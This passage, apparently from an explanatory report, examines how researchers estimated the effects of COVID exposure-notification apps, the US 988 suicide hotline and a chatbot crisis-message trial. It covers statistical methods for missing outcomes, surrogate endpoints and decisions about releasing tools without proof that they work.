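The estimate was 284,000 cases prevented, ranging from 108,000 to 450,000 as the inputs varied. That is nearly three for every infected person alerted. Since quarantine was imperfect and often started late, most of the prevented cases must be later infections in chains of transmission.

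The 6.0% is good evidence that the app alerted the right people. It is close to the 6.9% that human contact tracers found among close contacts, and only about 1% of the whole population tested positive in an average four-week stretch of that period. The evidence for the quarantine figure is much weaker. In one set of surveys, 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, although 65% of people intended to. Later surveys put adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues chose a value in between. Because the model multiplies its inputs, assuming that quarantine was 30% effective would have reduced the estimate to about 140,000.

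For the other method, Wymant and colleagues compared confirmed cases across 338 local authorities, the districts that run local services. This doesn't require knowing what people did after an alert. In the middle half of these districts, between 24.2% and 32.4% of residents used the app.

A simple comparison would have been misleading, because the app was more popular in rural and richer areas, which might have had fewer cases anyway. The team found that areas that later used the app more already had different case numbers before the launch. The app couldn't have caused this, so other differences between the areas must have. The team then sorted the areas into fifths by their earlier case numbers and compared only neighbours in the same fifth. Within those groups, later app use was no longer linked to cases before the launch, but it was still strongly linked to fewer cases afterwards.

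This comparison produced an estimate of 594,000 cases prevented (95% confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000). On average, each extra percentage point of app use was associated with 2.3% fewer cases. At that rate, an area where 30% of people used the app would have had about 11% fewer cases than a neighbouring area where 25% did. At the model's rate of 0.8% per point, the difference would have been about 4%.

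Wymant and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Matched neighbours may still have differed, for example in how many people wore masks. The 594,000 estimate would then include the effects of those differences and be too high. Alternatively, people who knew the app was tracking their contacts may have kept further away from others. The area comparison includes that benefit, but the model counts only alerts, so 284,000 would be too low. Wymant and colleagues think the true figure probably lies between the two.

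Recorded cases could also understate the app's benefit. Its symptom checker helped people book tests, so testing may have found a larger share of infections in areas with many users. Recorded cases would then have fallen by less than actual infections did.

About 1.9 million cases occurred in those months, so the app would have prevented 13% of the cases that would otherwise have happened by the lower estimate, or 24% by the higher one. The estimates of deaths prevented, 4,200 and 8,700, are less certain because they don't come from death records. The team multiplied the prevented cases by 1.47%, the share of confirmed cases that ended in death. If the app mostly protected younger people, it saved fewer lives than these estimates suggest.

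When the app stopped a user from infecting a neighbour without a smartphone, the neighbour's area had one case fewer. The area comparison includes that benefit, but even a randomized trial would miss it if it followed only the people assigned to use the app or go without it.

### What Washington measured and what it borrowed

Washington State's app, WA Notify, used the same technology from Apple and Google. By early 2022 it had about 1.7 million active users on a typical day. The researchers who evaluated it decided against comparing Washington with states that had no such app, because states differed in population density, politics and vaccination, and those differences affected both case numbers and the decision to adopt an app.

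They adapted the British model instead, and had better data for some of its inputs. Users could opt in to private counts of alerts and positive tests, collected with the Prio protocol. The evaluation ran from March 2021 to February 2022, and the table gives the average inputs for the period when each variant was dominant. The last row is the product of those inputs.

| Input | Source | Alpha | Delta | Omicron |
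|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | Server records and private counts | 28,000 | 162,000 | 899,000 |
| Alerts that reached an infected person | Private counts | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Infected people who quarantined | Survey | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Onward infections still preventable | Timing of alerts, combined with studies of other populations | 40% | 32% | 53% |
| Cases in each prevented chain | State case records and assumptions about how infections spread | 11 | 27 | 7 |
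| Cases prevented | | 2,600 | 12,500 | 41,100 |

These add up to about 56,000. The researchers calculated each day separately and got 64,000, with a range from 35,000 to 92,000.

Nearly all of that range comes from varying one input, the share who quarantined. The researchers replaced 56% with 30% for the low figure and 80% for the high one. They examined the doubts about the other rows separately, so the range doesn't include them and isn't a confidence interval.

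The 56% needs a wide uncertainty range because it comes from an online survey that people could open from an alert. In an earlier evaluation, which covered the app's first four months, phones displayed an estimated 34,500 alerts, but only 1,132 people answered the first survey and 219 answered a follow-up two weeks later. In the first survey, 42% planned to quarantine, and in the follow-up, 64% said they had done so in some form. People seldom do more than they intended, so those who had quarantined were probably more likely to answer the second survey. The researchers averaged the two results to get 53%.

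Even if everyone answered a survey honestly, it wouldn't show how many people stayed at home because of an alert. Some would have stayed at home without one, for instance because they felt ill, and the model counts all of them as an effect of the app.

The last input increases the total the most. WA Notify directly prevented an estimated 8,700 infections, and the other 55,000 or so are infections that those 8,700 would have led to. The researchers assumed that people who avoided one infection would not then catch the virus from someone else. Many probably did during the Omicron wave, when the state recorded 670,000 cases in three months. The estimate of directly prevented infections is therefore more reliable, though it still depends on the survey.

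Using the private counts more than halved the estimate of cases prevented. For the first four months, the researchers had two estimates of how many alerted people were infected. Human contact tracers' records suggested 12.1%, but they included many people who lived with the infected person and were at higher risk than a stranger on a bus. The early private counts suggested 5.1%. With 53% of alerted people quarantining, the first figure gives 6,240 cases prevented and the second 2,636. A number borrowed from another source can easily double an estimate, so a maker should replace it with a count from its own users where it can.

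State records alone could hardly have confirmed the final result. If the app prevented 64,000 cases, it reduced Washington's total by about 5.5%, which nobody could pick out of a graph of the state's cases in a year with three variants and a vaccination campaign. The estimate is plausible mainly because each step in the chain is plausible.

### Fewer deaths than expected after 988

In July 2022 the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national suicide hotline with 988, and spent about $1.5 billion on the service and its call centres. Contacts more than doubled. In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, Vishal Patel and two colleagues used death certificates to estimate whether the change had saved lives.

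AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes how researchers fitted a statistical model to suicides from 1999 until the launch and projected it forward. The model predicted 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7% to 13.1%. The researchers had no information about whether anyone in this age group had ever called 988.

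A forecast can be wrong for many reasons, so they made several comparisons.

| Group | Use of the crisis line | Suicides compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls grew most | Up 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls grew least | Up 23.6% | 10.6% lower |
| Ages 65 and over, whole country | Less likely to use 988 | 4.5% lower |
| Young people in England | No comparable change of crisis line | No similar fall |

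Cancer deaths, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly either. Together, these results make it less likely that the fall came from a fault in the records or a trend shared by other countries. They can't rule out something else that helped young Americans at the same time.

The comparison between states looks like the best evidence for 988, but a straight line through the two groups of states implies that suicides would have been about 9% below the forecast even in a state where calls hadn't grown. The relationship may not be linear, and 988 could have helped without more calls, for instance if centres answered faster. But the simplest explanation is that the forecast was too high everywhere, and that only the difference between the groups is related to calls.

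If whatever reduced suicides by 4.5% among people over 65 had nothing to do with 988, and helped young people equally, 988 would account for a reduction of 6.5%, or about 2,600 fewer deaths.

### Was the forecast too high?

The predicted 39,901 deaths equal about 17.5 a year for every 100,000 people aged 15 to 34. That is roughly the rate in 2021, the highest for this age group between 2014 and 2024. The estimate of lives saved therefore assumes that, without 988, the rate would have stayed near its peak. If the predicted rate were lower by one death per 100,000 a year, the estimate of 4,372 lives saved would fall by about 2,300.

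The suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 seems to have been falling before the new number launched in mid-2022. It was 15.2 per 100,000 in 2021, 13.6 in 2022 and 13.5 in 2023, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). If the rate had stayed at 15.2 until the launch, it would have had to drop to 12.0 for the rest of 2022 to average 13.6, then rise back to 13.5 in 2023. A decline that began before the launch is much more likely. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%* also dates the downward trend at ages 15 to 34 from 2021.

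Patel's team repeated the forecast without the pandemic years and still found fewer deaths than expected. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Patel takes this to mean that suicides weren't just returning to their pre-pandemic level. The check is useful, but youth suicide had been rising for most of the decade before 2020, so a forecast based on those years still assumes that the rise would have continued.

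The choice of age group also raises doubt. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together, and the large fall appeared when they broke the data down by age. Young adults were a sensible group to examine because they use 988 the most. But researchers who look at several groups are more likely to find a large difference in one of them by chance, and the published interval doesn't seem to account for that.

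### Why some states called more

Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that the growth in calls across states was unlikely to be random. States where calls grew most may also have spent more on other kinds of suicide prevention, or done more to encourage people to seek help. The states differ in obvious ways. The ten with the most growth include New York, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Vermont, while the ten with the least include Texas, Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and South Carolina.

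Other crisis services were also growing. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a survey of state agencies that found use of mobile crisis teams, who visit people in distress, had risen by 40% since 2022. Use of crisis stabilization centres, where people can stay briefly, had more than doubled. If these services grew fastest in the same states as calls to 988, death records can't show which of them helped.

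As the British study suggests, Patel's team could check whether the states where calls later grew most were already doing better than forecast before July 2022. If they were, 988 can't be the whole explanation. The team could also compare neighbouring states with similar earlier trends, though 50 states would provide far fewer good matches than 338 local authorities.

Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, compared states differently and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Before 988, some states failed to answer many of their own calls, which then went unanswered or to a centre elsewhere. These states had the most to gain from the new funding. Hansen and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in another over the same period:

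effect = (after − before, states with large gaps) − (after − before, states with small gaps).

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as higher gun ownership in one, and any national trend that affects both equally. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention.

States with larger gaps started answering more of their calls, but their suicide rates didn't fall detectably more than other states' rates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. This comparison is probably fairer than one based on how much calls grew afterwards, because enthusiasm for 988 can't have caused states' earlier failures to answer calls.

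It doesn't directly contradict the JAMA result. Every state got the easy-to-remember number at once, so if that was the main benefit, the subtraction would have removed it. An effect limited to people under 35 would also be harder to see in a rate for all ages. But if answering many more calls made no visible difference to deaths, calls are less likely to explain an 18% fall in some states. 988 may well have saved some young people's lives, but probably far fewer than 4,372.

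Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called the JAMA findings "very heartening" but wants other researchers to replicate them (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). More years of data would narrow the chance error, which is already small, but the forecast becomes less believable the further it runs from 2022.

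### A tool with 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 Americans install a local tool that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts. At the general US rate of 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people, about 14 of them would die by suicide in a year. If the tool prevented half of those deaths, which would be a very large effect, it would save about seven people.

The United States had 49,476 suicides in 2022, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, and 49,316 in 2023, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025. The total fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024, about seventy times the reduction the tool achieved.

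The total would vary by chance even if nothing about the country changed. When N deaths occur independently, the count typically varies by about √N, which here is 221. The tool would have to prevent about 875 deaths for the change from one year to the next to stand out from chance by the standard used in the trial calculations. That would take about 12 million users if the tool halved their risk, or about 30 million if it reduced their risk by a fifth, which is more realistic.

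The same comparison can be made for the earlier cases.

| | Expected without it | Estimated fall | Fall divided by √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS app, lower estimate | 2,176,000 cases | 284,000 (13%) | 193 |
| WA Notify | 1,169,000 cases | 64,000 (5.5%) | 59 |
| 988, ages 15–34 | 39,901 deaths | 4,372 (11%) | 22 |
| Local tool, 100,000 users | 48,824 deaths | 7 (0.015%) | 0.03 |

A high number in the last column is necessary but not sufficient to show that an intervention works. Infections come in clusters and suicide rates drift, so the real variation is larger than √N. The 988 result is far too large to be chance, but people still dispute it because they disagree about how many deaths to expect without the hotline. A local tool's effect would be too small to distinguish from chance.

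A tool's effect would be easier to detect if all 100,000 users lived in one small state. In Vermont, where 105 people died by suicide in 2024, halving the users' risk would prevent about eight deaths a year. But Vermont's count varies by about ten through chance alone, so researchers would need roughly 25 years of records from before the tool and another 25 from after it, and much else would change in the state in that time. Because of this chance variation, the American Association of Suicidology warns against drawing conclusions from a single year's state figures.

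People who install a crisis tool may also be at higher risk than average. At a yearly risk of 1%, about 1,000 of 100,000 users would die each year, and a tool that halved the risk would prevent about 500 of those deaths. The national total would fall by about as much as it did between 2023 and 2024. Statisticians would notice such a fall but would have no way to connect it to the tool.

Counting suicide attempts instead of deaths gives larger numbers. Americans reported about 2.9 million attempts in 2024, or roughly 59 for every suicide. But that figure comes from a survey, which can't measure the national total precisely enough to detect a drop of a few hundred attempts. There is also no complete register of attempts, because many never reach a hospital.

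### What a larger maker could do

The maker also needs to know where its users are. The NHS app asked users for half their postcode. A maker that collects nothing doesn't have even that, but the store that distributes its software may be able to supply rough totals by region.

If usage is the same everywhere, researchers can't use those totals to compare areas. When a company switches on a feature for every phone in a country on the same day, they can compare only before and after, and the dispute over 988 shows how much the result then depends on the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. It is better if usage varies on its own, but areas with higher usage may also be richer, healthier or more cautious, which could explain any difference in outcomes.

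A large company can avoid both problems by launching first in randomly chosen regions. The British study compared areas to approximate such an experiment. WhatsApp instead released Scam Alert in countries where English is widely spoken, which differ from other countries in many ways. If Meta had launched first in a random half of each country's regions, it could have compared fraud reports between the two halves without collecting data from users' phones. It would have needed many regions as well as many users, because with only a few regions, one unusual city could determine the result.

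The quality of the register would limit what Meta could learn, because police hear about only some scams. That wouldn't distort the percentage difference if victims reported the same share everywhere, but a warning might teach people to recognise and report scams they otherwise wouldn't have reported. Reports could then rise in the regions with the tool even as losses fell. Death certificates don't have this weakness, since a warning on a phone doesn't affect whether a death is registered, but they arrive slowly. According to Ahmad and colleagues, final US figures are usually available 11 months after the end of the year. The maker of a harmful message could keep showing it for more than a year before the deaths appeared in the official record.

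## What has to be assumed when outcomes are missing

Koko never learned what happened to 928 of the 1,580 people in its trial, because they didn't answer its follow-up question. The other methods leave similar gaps because some people ignore a survey, never export a file, or die without anyone connecting the death to a tool. Any estimate of a tool's effect therefore includes an assumption about people whose outcomes are unknown. Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend than others, and simple arithmetic shows how much the estimate depends on each.

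### Assuming nothing

The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumptions at all about the missing outcomes. This leaves a range, the worst-case bounds, that contains every effect the data can't rule out. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the calculation. Suppose a share a of a group answers a yes-or-no question, and a fraction m of those people say yes. If u is the unknown fraction of the silent people whose true answer is yes, then

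true rate = a × m + (1 − a) × u.

If a is the share of people who answered and m is the rate among them, the true rate lies between a × m and a × m + (1 − a), because u, the rate among people who didn't answer, can be anything from 0 to 1. The width of that range is 1 − a, the share of people who didn't answer.

| Koko's groups | People | Answered | Had used a service | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
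|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra messages | 775 | 325 | 159 | 20.5% | 78.6% |
| List of services only | 805 | 327 | 130 | 16.1% | 75.5% |

The estimated effect of the extra messages is lowest if we assume that none of the people with missing outcomes who got the messages used a service, and that all of those in the comparison group did. The effect is then 20.5 − 75.5, or −55 percentage points. The opposite assumption gives about +62. Before the trial, the effect could have been anywhere from −100 to +100, so the trial narrowed the range but didn't establish whether the messages help or harm.

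A larger trial with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide, because the number of people who don't answer would grow in proportion. A higher response rate would narrow it. With a nine-point difference among those who answer, about 92% of people would have to answer for the worst-case range to exclude zero.

Complete records alone don't show whether an intervention worked if nobody assigned it at random. Spring Health's crisis team reached 49% of the people it tried to phone, but nobody knows how those people would have done without the call, or how the others would have done with it. Even if Spring Health's modelled rates were exact, the calls could have changed the share of people reporting suicidal thoughts again by anything from −52 to +48 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

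Many statisticians find such ranges useless because they can be so wide. William Cochran tried them on surveys in the 1950s and gave them up as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). In Dominitz and Manski's own example, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted for a US election poll in May 2024 responded, and 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

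Nobody believes either end of that range, or that all 478 people in Koko's comparison group who didn't respond used a crisis service. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers should still start with the full range and add assumptions gradually, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

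### Adding one assumption at a time

Each row of this table makes a single assumption about Koko's trial. The figures leave out sampling error, which would widen every row.

| Assumption | Effect of the extra messages, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −55 to +62 |
| The messages never discourage anyone | 0 to +62 |
| In each group, silent users used services no more often than those who answered | −19 to +33 |
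| In each group, the two rates were within 10 points of each other | −3 to +21 |
| In each group, they were within 5 points of each other | +3 to +15 |
| In each group, they were the same | +9 |
| No silent user used a service | +4 |

Most researchers assume that people who didn't answer resemble those who did, and Koko's main result depends on this. Jaroszewski and colleagues compared the two groups using what Koko had recorded beforehand. They found no statistically significant differences, although 50.6% of the users who didn't answer were at high risk, compared with 45.8% of those who did. They also had software fill in the missing answers 1,000 times, and the result barely changed. But the software used the answers of users with similar records, so this check depended on much the same assumption. Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning researchers usually fill in missing data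 this way too, so a more powerful model wouldn't solve the problem.

Asking silent users again would be a real check. Suppose Koko had picked 100 of them at random from each group and kept asking until 80 answered. The share of people with unknown outcomes would have fallen from 59% to about 12%, and the worst-case range would have narrowed from 117 points to about 23, not counting sampling error. Some of these people would have been in distress and wanted to be left alone, so a maker would have to decide how many reminders are acceptable.

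If the maker can't ask again, it can assume that the users who didn't answer were roughly similar, rather than identical, to those who did. Koko's effect stays above zero as long as the two differed by less than about 8 points in each group. No one can tell from Koko's records whether this holds.

Counting non-responses as "no" can create an effect where none exists, even though it looks cautious and gives the lower figures that Jaroszewski and colleagues report for the full sample. Suppose the messages had no effect and 40% of each group used a service, but 50% of the treatment group answered the follow-up and 40% of the comparison group did. Counting non-responses as "no" would give 20% against 16%, the same four-point gap that Koko found. Koko's response rates were 41.9% and 40.6%, too close for non-response to explain much of its result in this way. A message that asks people to look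 out for a follow-up could easily produce a larger difference in response rates.

The same assumption was true for the Dutch helpline 113, because someone who closed the page before the end can't have pressed its "helpline" button. If everyone who left counts as not pressing it, the rates are 20.0% with the tailored page and 23.5% with the general one. Van der Burgt and colleagues recorded a choice for 60 more people than completed the trial and don't say which button those people pressed. Even if all 60 pressed "helpline" and were in the same group, the effect would be between −13 and +6 percentage points. A maker can avoid much of the problem of missing answers by choosing an outcome that the device records, though a tap is a weak proxy.

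The assumption that a message never discourages anyone is the least useful for judging safety, because it rules out harm without evidence. Results could contradict it only if the whole worst-case range were below zero. Many people would have made the same assumption about the online skills course that appeared to increase self-harm.

All the figures in the table describe the effect of assigning people to the extra messages. About a fifth of the people assigned to them never saw Koko's answers to common worries. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) warns that when some people don't receive an intervention, filling in missing outcomes doesn't give bounds on the effect of the intervention itself.

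### How different the silent users would have to be

A tipping-point analysis finds the assumption at which a result disappears, so that readers can judge whether that assumption is plausible. Suppose silent people in Koko's comparison group used services at the same rate as those who answered, 39.8%. Let u be the rate among the 450 silent people in the treatment group. The effect is zero when

(159 + 450u) / 775 = 0.398,

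which gives a u of about 33%. The comparable figure for people in the treatment group who answered was 48.9%. The result would stop being statistically significant much sooner, at about 46%.

Replacing the 39.8% with 20% or 60% barely changes the gap needed to erase the effect. If 20% of silent people in the comparison group used a service, the effect would vanish once the rate among silent people in the treatment group was down to 13%, seven points lower. If 60% did, it would vanish at 54%, six points lower.

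Embarrassment could produce such a gap. Koko had urged the treatment group to contact a service, and those who hadn't done so may have preferred not to answer. Suppose the messages had no effect and 40% of each group used a service. In the comparison group, 41% of people answer, whether or not they used a service. In the treatment group, 50% of those who used a service answer, but only 35% of those who didn't. The response rate is then 41% in both groups, and the reported rate of use is 49% in the treatment group and 40% in the comparison group, almost exactly what Koko found.

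Koko's records couldn't have shown this. Among people who answered, the two groups were similar at the start, with 45.2% of the treatment group and 46.5% of the comparison group at high risk, but the embarrassment would depend on what people did afterwards. Still, a 15-point difference in willingness to answer an anonymous chatbot is fairly large. Koko's messages probably helped, though perhaps by less than nine points.

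### Comparing people who would have answered anyway

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a narrower range that applies only to people who would answer whichever group they were in. Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, explains the method using job training, where researchers can compare wages only for people who find work. Applied to a follow-up survey, it works like this:

1. Assume that the intervention makes some people more likely to answer and nobody less likely. (The method also works if the effect is only in the other direction.)
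2. Everyone who answered in the comparison group would then have answered in the treatment group too. The treatment group's answers come from people like these, plus some extra people who answered only because of the intervention.
3. The difference between the response rates shows how many extra people there are.
4. Nobody knows which people they are, so remove that number from those with the best outcomes to get the lowest possible effect, then from those with the worst outcomes to get the highest.

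In Koko's trial, about 10 of the 325 people who answered in the treatment group would be extra. The effect is 7.5 points if the 10 people removed had all used a service, and 10.7 if none of them had. This range is narrow partly because it excludes the majority who would not answer. Accounting for sampling error would lower the bottom of the range to about zero.

Lee's bounds can also be narrow and wrong. In the embarrassment example, the messages made some people more likely to answer and others less likely, which breaks the assumption in step 1. Because the response rates were equal, the method would remove nobody and report an effect of nine points when the true effect was zero. The bounds can exclude the true effect even when few people break the assumption. In an example from Okamoto's *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), only 2.5% of people break it, and the bounds run from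 0.02 to 1.46 although the true effect is zero.

Semenova found that the assumption fails for Job Corps, the US training programme Lee used as an example. Semenova's version lets the direction differ between kinds of people, but it needs detailed records about those people, which an anonymous tool doesn't have.

The method is more trustworthy when the maker knows why response rates differ. In an earlier illustration, a useless pause reminded people that they could export their feedback. The export rate rose from 3.2% to 4.0%, and the share of exporters who felt better from 50% to 60%. Removing a fifth of the pause group's exports puts the pause's estimated effect between 0 and +25 points, a range that correctly includes zero.

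Lee's bounds also help with outcomes that have no natural upper limit, such as money lost to scammers. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies both worst-case bounds and Lee's bounds to a study of the value of people's farm animals. The worst-case bounds required replacing each missing value with either $0 or the highest value anyone reported, $59,304. Lee's bounds put the effect between $318 and $714 for people who would always respond.

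### From helpline taps to deaths

Even if every user answered, helpline contacts would still be only a proxy for harm, and a proxy needs its own assumptions. The best-known is a criterion that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Let T be which of two crisis messages a person saw, S whether they tapped its helpline link, and Y whether they later harmed themselves. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) writes the criterion as

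T ⊥ Y | S,

which means that T and Y are independent once S is known. Among people who tapped, those who saw the new message must be at the same risk as those who saw the old one, and likewise among people who didn't tap. All of the message's effect on self-harm then shows up in the taps.

Here is what can happen if that isn't true. Each invented column has 10,000 people.

| | Old message | New message, criterion holds | New message, which also upsets people who don't tap |
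|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped the link | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Of those, harmed themselves | 20 (2%) | 30 (2%) | 30 (2%) |
| Didn't tap | 9,000 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Of those, harmed themselves | 360 (4%) | 340 (4%) | 374 (4.4%) |
| Total who harmed themselves | 380 | 370 | 404 |

In the last column, taps rose by half and people who tapped did better than people who didn't, but 24 more people harmed themselves than with the old message. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can occur even when the proxy and the outcome are perfectly correlated, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016).

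In medicine, drugs have corrected a warning sign and still increased deaths. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

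*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. For a crisis message, the conditions are that people who tap do at least as well as people who don't, that the new message doesn't reduce taps, and that among people who behave the same way, those who saw the new message do no worse than those who didn't. Private totals can test only the second condition, because testing the others requires knowing who came to harm. The conditions concern averages, so a message that met all three could still harm some people while helping more people.

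Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines several early signs into one prediction of a later outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes how researchers use older data, in which they know both the early signs and the eventual outcome, to learn to predict the outcome from the signs. They then apply the prediction to both groups in a new experiment and compare the averages. In principle, a phone could privately calculate its owner's predicted risk from taps, replies and mood the next day, and contribute only that number to a noisy total.

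The prediction has to work equally well for people who saw the message and people who didn't, and for people in the old data and people in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls the first requirement surrogacy and the second comparability. A prediction based on data from a health system's patients could easily fail the comparability requirement when applied to anonymous users of a browser extension.

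Hidden causes can also bias the index. People with a supportive friend may be more likely to call a helpline and less likely to attempt suicide, so the index would count some of the friend's effect as an effect of the call. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding can exaggerate estimates of long-term effects, and that short-term engagement with a product can rise while the number of people who keep using it falls.

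*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a cruder method that companies sometimes use, which is to multiply a short-run effect by a conversion factor. A maker would be doing this if it claimed that every thousand helpline taps saved a certain number of lives. To justify the factor, it would need large trials of crisis messages that measured both taps and deaths, and none exist. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since US states that began answering many more crisis calls after 988 launched did not have a detectably larger fall in suicides than other states.

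### When the tool reports nothing

If a tool sends back no information, then without further assumptions its effect on a yes-or-no outcome could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points. For deaths, public records narrow this range slightly. A tool with 100,000 users could prevent at most the suicides expected among them in a year, about 14, but it could cause about 60 times that many before the increase became noticeable in the national total.

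Any narrower estimate has to combine laboratory tests, results from other people's trials and a plausible account of how the tool works. Suppose a maker's tests suggest that its detector catches 60–80% of crises, and the maker uses Koko's effect of four to nine percentage points. Then for every 1,000 users in crisis, 24 to 72 more would contact a service. This calculation is reasonable, but none of its inputs were measured on the tool's own users.

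An effect measured in one setting can be applied to another only if the users, message, timing and alternatives are similar. Manski points out that randomization gives no special reason to expect a result to hold outside the trial. The table compares Koko's trial with Viridia's browser extension.

| | Koko, 2017 | The Guardian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People seeking peer support, with an average age of 18 in a separate survey | People talking to AI chatbots |
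| Message | A list of crisis services, plus answers to common worries | A pause with links to crisis services |
| Timing | Straight after a worrying post | After a persistent pattern or a serious sign |
| Alternative | The list alone | A chatbot that may already have recommended help |

The biggest difference between the Guardian and Koko's trial is in the messages. The Guardian's pause resembles the list that everyone in the trial received, including the comparison group. The trial measured what Koko's extra messages added to a list, so its nine points aren't evidence about the effect of a list alone. Viridia could make the pause more like Koko's messages by adding answers to common worries. It could also test how often chatbots recommend help before the pause appears. Without user data, it can't find out how closely its users resemble Koko's.

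A maker can assume that an effect elsewhere is within some amount δ of the original, which is weaker than assuming the two are identical. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes this kind of assumption, which Manski and John Pepper proposed for average outcomes. If δ is 5 points, Koko's confidence interval of 2 to 17 becomes −3 to 22 for the new tool. But 5 may be too small, because 113, which borrowed Koko's idea, got an estimate about 12 points lower than Koko's.

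A maker could instead assume that both trials measured the same true effect. That would narrow the estimate to between about 2 and 4 points, where their confidence intervals overlap, but the difference between the two results makes the assumption doubtful.

### Acting without proof

Some people think a cheap, reversible intervention doesn't need proof that it works. Jaroszewski and colleagues wanted more research on Koko's messages, but wrote that people "may benefit from" their immediate use. A list of helplines costs little, users can close it, and the maker can remove it in the next update. A trial that counted deaths could need millions of people, so requiring proof of fewer deaths would rule out nearly every small tool.

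The usual standard of proof also tolerates one kind of mistake more than the other. Manski notes that medical trials conventionally accept a 5% chance of approving a treatment that doesn't work, but a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that does. Statistical theory doesn't show that this balance is right for patients, and the convention ignores how much harm each mistake would do.

Others point to well-meant help that may have done harm. The online skills course was cheap, voluntary and easy to withdraw, but it may have increased self-harm. Psychological debriefing, in which survivors of a traumatic event talk it through soon afterwards, also seemed kind. In a British trial with burn patients, published in 1997, 26% of those who had a debriefing had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who did not. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which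 may explain some of the difference. In both cases, researchers found the possible harm because they had a comparison group and followed people for a year or more.

These cases weaken the argument from reversibility. A maker can withdraw a harmful message only if it finds out about the harm, and if its tool reports nothing, it probably won't find out.

Manski describes two rules for choosing when nobody can assign believable probabilities. Suppose a tool might cause up to 7 extra cases of self-harm per 1,000 users, as the skills course appeared to, or prevent up to 10. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That means withholding the tool, since nothing gets worse without it. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible mistake is smallest. That means releasing the tool, since releasing it could add at most 7 cases, while withholding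 it could leave 10 unprevented.

If the maker can give the tool to some people and not others, the minimax-regret share is 10/(10 + 7), or 59%. This limits the loss from either mistake. Choosing those people at random also creates a comparison group, though the maker still needs some way to learn the outcomes. Neither rule can replace evidence about which effects are possible. With a range of −100 to +100, maximin rejects any tool, and minimax regret gives it to half the people.

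Releasing a tool without proof that it works is easiest to justify when it adds an option without replacing other help, when similar messages have done no detectable harm, and when the maker has at least one way to notice problems, such as an anonymous follow-up question. A plain list of helplines probably meets the first two conditions. A scam warning also seems a reasonable risk, because the most likely harms are that it annoys users or leads them to block an honest sender, which they can often recognise and report.

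The case for waiting is stronger when a tool tries to change how people in distress think or cope, because the skills course and debriefing tried to do the same. The maker of such a tool should first test it on volunteers who agree to let researchers check their medical records, even if the finished product will never collect user data.
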